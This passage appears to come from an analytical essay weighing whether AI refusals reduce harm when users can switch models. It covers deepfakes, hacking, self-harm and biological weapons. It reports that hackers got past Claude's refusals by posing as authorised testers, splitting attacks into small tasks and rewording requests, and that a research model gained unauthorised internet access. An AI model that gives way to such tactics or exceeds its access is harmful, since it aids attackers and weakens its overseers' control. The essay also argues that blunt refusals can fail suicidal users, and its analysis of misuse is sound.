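Yet Grok seems to have made far more sexualized pictures of real people than most of these services could. It was free, needed no skill and posted the results to an audience. Many people who typed a request under a stranger's photo would never have visited a nudify site, so m was probably low for them. Any pictures they might have made elsewhere would also have had fewer viewers. Limits on a famous service should, by the break-even rule, prevent a lot of casual abuse but very little organized abuse. Nobody appears to have checked this by comparing traffic to nudify sites before and after xAI restricted Grok.

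In February 2026 UNICEF, the UN children's agency, estimated that people had made sexually explicit deepfakes of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries in the previous year. The estimate comes from surveys of children, who usually can't know which model someone used.

### Hacking and fraud

Reports from AI companies suggest that many criminals prefer to try to trick the most capable model they can get, rather than use a weakly guarded one that would refuse less often.

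In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a hacking group, which it linked to the Chinese state, had used Claude to target about 30 companies and government agencies. The hackers told Claude they worked for a security firm carrying out authorized tests, and divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. A few of the break-ins succeeded. The group could have used an open Chinese model that was less likely to refuse, but chose an American one whose owner was watching for misuse and eventually closed the group's accounts.

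Google's threat researchers found a similar preference lower in the market. In February 2026 they examined Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised to criminals as a custom-built AI for hacking. It was actually a wrapper around several commercial and open products, including Gemini. This suggests that the sellers had no good unguarded model available.

A hacker who stole a large amount of data from the Mexican government also used mainstream models, Bloomberg reported that month. Claude objected at first, but he kept rewording his instructions until it cooperated. When he got stuck, he turned to ChatGPT, which refused to help, according to OpenAI. As the displacement argument predicts, he tried another model, but it was also well guarded.

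Criminals do use open models for narrower tasks. Google reported in November 2025 that Russian military hackers had sent Ukrainian targets malware that used one of Alibaba's open Qwen models to write commands for searching the victim's computer. The task was simple enough for a weaker model. Malware that depends on a closed model also stops working when the developer closes the account behind it.

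In February 2026, OpenAI published a rare case in which outsiders can see what a user did after being refused. In October 2025, someone with apparent links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the same user asked it to edit a progress report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The case concerns propaganda, and one person's behavior can't give a displacement rate, but the refusal didn't stop the campaign.

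These reports are a biased sample, because each company sees only its own users and describes only the ones it caught. A criminal who runs Qwen on his own computer appears in none of them, which is part of why criminals seem to prefer strong models. The quality of the alternatives is better evidence than these reports. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, DeepSeek's models trailed the best American ones most clearly in software engineering and hacking.

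Refusing to help with a difficult attack therefore passes the break-even rule, because the refusal helps even if the hacker switches models immediately. But a fraudster who wants a convincing email in good English loses nothing by switching, because almost any model can write one.

### Self-harm and dependence

Most people who come to harm through long conversations with a chatbot are using mainstream services, because most chatbot users do. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, each figure is about 1.2 million people a week. Not all of these people came to harm, and many would have been suicidal without a chatbot. The estimates depend on OpenAI's own methods for detecting rare conversations,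 which it says are difficult to measure.

Character.AI had roughly 20 million monthly users at the time, so ChatGPT had at least 40 times as many. If both had caused the same total harm, Character.AI would have caused at least 40 times as much per user.

The gap is smaller when measured by time. Among the Australian children in Qustodio's data, ChatGPT's users spent 11 minutes a day on it and PolyBuzz's users spent 47, Scoop reported. For every 100 children, that comes to about 250 minutes a day on ChatGPT and 90 on PolyBuzz. If a minute on PolyBuzz were about three times as harmful as a minute on ChatGPT, the two would do equal harm in total. A ratio that high is easy to believe, since children spend much of their ChatGPT time on homework. However, the data come from families that install monitoring software, who may not be typical.

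Many people also confide in general-purpose assistants. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12% of American teenagers said they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 16% for casual conversation. One in five adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which Common Sense Media set up to test AI for children, sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch, and in October it rated the product an unacceptable risk. In the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role-play. But when testers on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or eating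 disorders, OpenAI sent the parents no alerts. OpenAI had enforced the rule whose failure would make the most embarrassing headline, but a protection that could save a life didn't work. Common Sense Media campaigns on children's safety, so the institute may judge harshly, but it is easy to check whether an alert arrived.

Refusing more often may not help suicidal users. They need a response that keeps them talking and leads them to help, and a blunt refusal may send them to a companion app with fewer protections. Because large services have so many users, slightly better responses there could do more good than a strict rule at a small service.

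### Biological weapons

Refusals about biology matter most if the strict models know much more than the permissive ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones on its general index of ability. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, which include most of the strongest open ones, had trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023. The estimates differ because they compare different sets of models, and neither measures biology specifically.

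The open models are also easier to misuse. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American AI to win customers from Chinese AI, but other results also suggest that open models are easier to misuse. In the test by Weidener and colleagues, Mistral, DeepSeek and Meta models refused few of the clearly harmful biology requests, even though the testers didn't use any trick.

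Suppose a new closed model is the first that could give someone real help in building a biological weapon. While open models are weaker, refusing determined people reduces the danger even if they all move to an open model, because they get less help there. Once an open model catches up, a and h are equal, and refusing no longer reduces the danger from anyone willing to switch. If open models lag by seven months, strict refusals delay the danger by about that long. Governments could use the time to improve the screening of DNA orders or stockpile protective equipment, but if nobody uses it, the refusals only postpone the problem.

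The lag may be shorter in biology than in general, because existing open models came close to OpenAI's deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss on most biology tests.

How much any model adds to what a person can learn online is also uncertain. In February 2026, the research group Active Site published a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. Half of them could use AI models as well as the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core series of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The trial is unusually direct evidence of how much risk models add, and it suggests that they added little for beginners. But so few people finished that the trial could have missed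 a useful effect. It also tested only beginners using models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much the far stronger models of late 2026 would help either beginners or trained biologists.

### Models the public never uses

Some risks don't involve a user. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains such models without live internet access. No refusal could have prevented the incident, because nobody outside the company had asked the model for anything.

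On November 24 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The accounts come from unnamed employees, who may not represent their colleagues, but neither company denied the problem in its reported response.

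The earlier cost comparison shows why reputation may protect the public poorly here. There, a company adopted a safeguard if the expected loss it prevented, d × L, exceeded its cost, C. But an internal accident becomes a scandal only if outsiders hear about it. If they do so with probability q, the condition becomes

d × q × L > C

In the invented example, a safeguard saved an incumbent $100 million a year and cost $10 million. If outsiders would learn of only one accident in 20, the saving falls to $5 million, which is less than the cost, so the incumbent does without the safeguard. Everybody would notice a catastrophe, so q, the chance that outsiders find out, is 1. Reputational pressure is weakest for near misses, which could teach companies and regulators how to avoid a catastrophe.

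Reputation can also make q smaller. A company that admits an accident gets bad press it might have avoided by hiding it, so a company worried about its reputation has a reason to keep quiet. Meta's permissive chatbot rules lasted until a reporter obtained them. OpenAI did disclose its pause, perhaps because it expected the news to leak or wanted credit for acting responsibly. But the public can't tell how many similar accidents companies have hidden.

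Employees who talk to reporters raise q, and laws can too. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The state can keep these summaries confidential, so they may inform officials without creating public pressure. Only a few very rich companies can train models this powerful, and users can't tell from a chatbot's refusals how well its developer controls its unreleased models.
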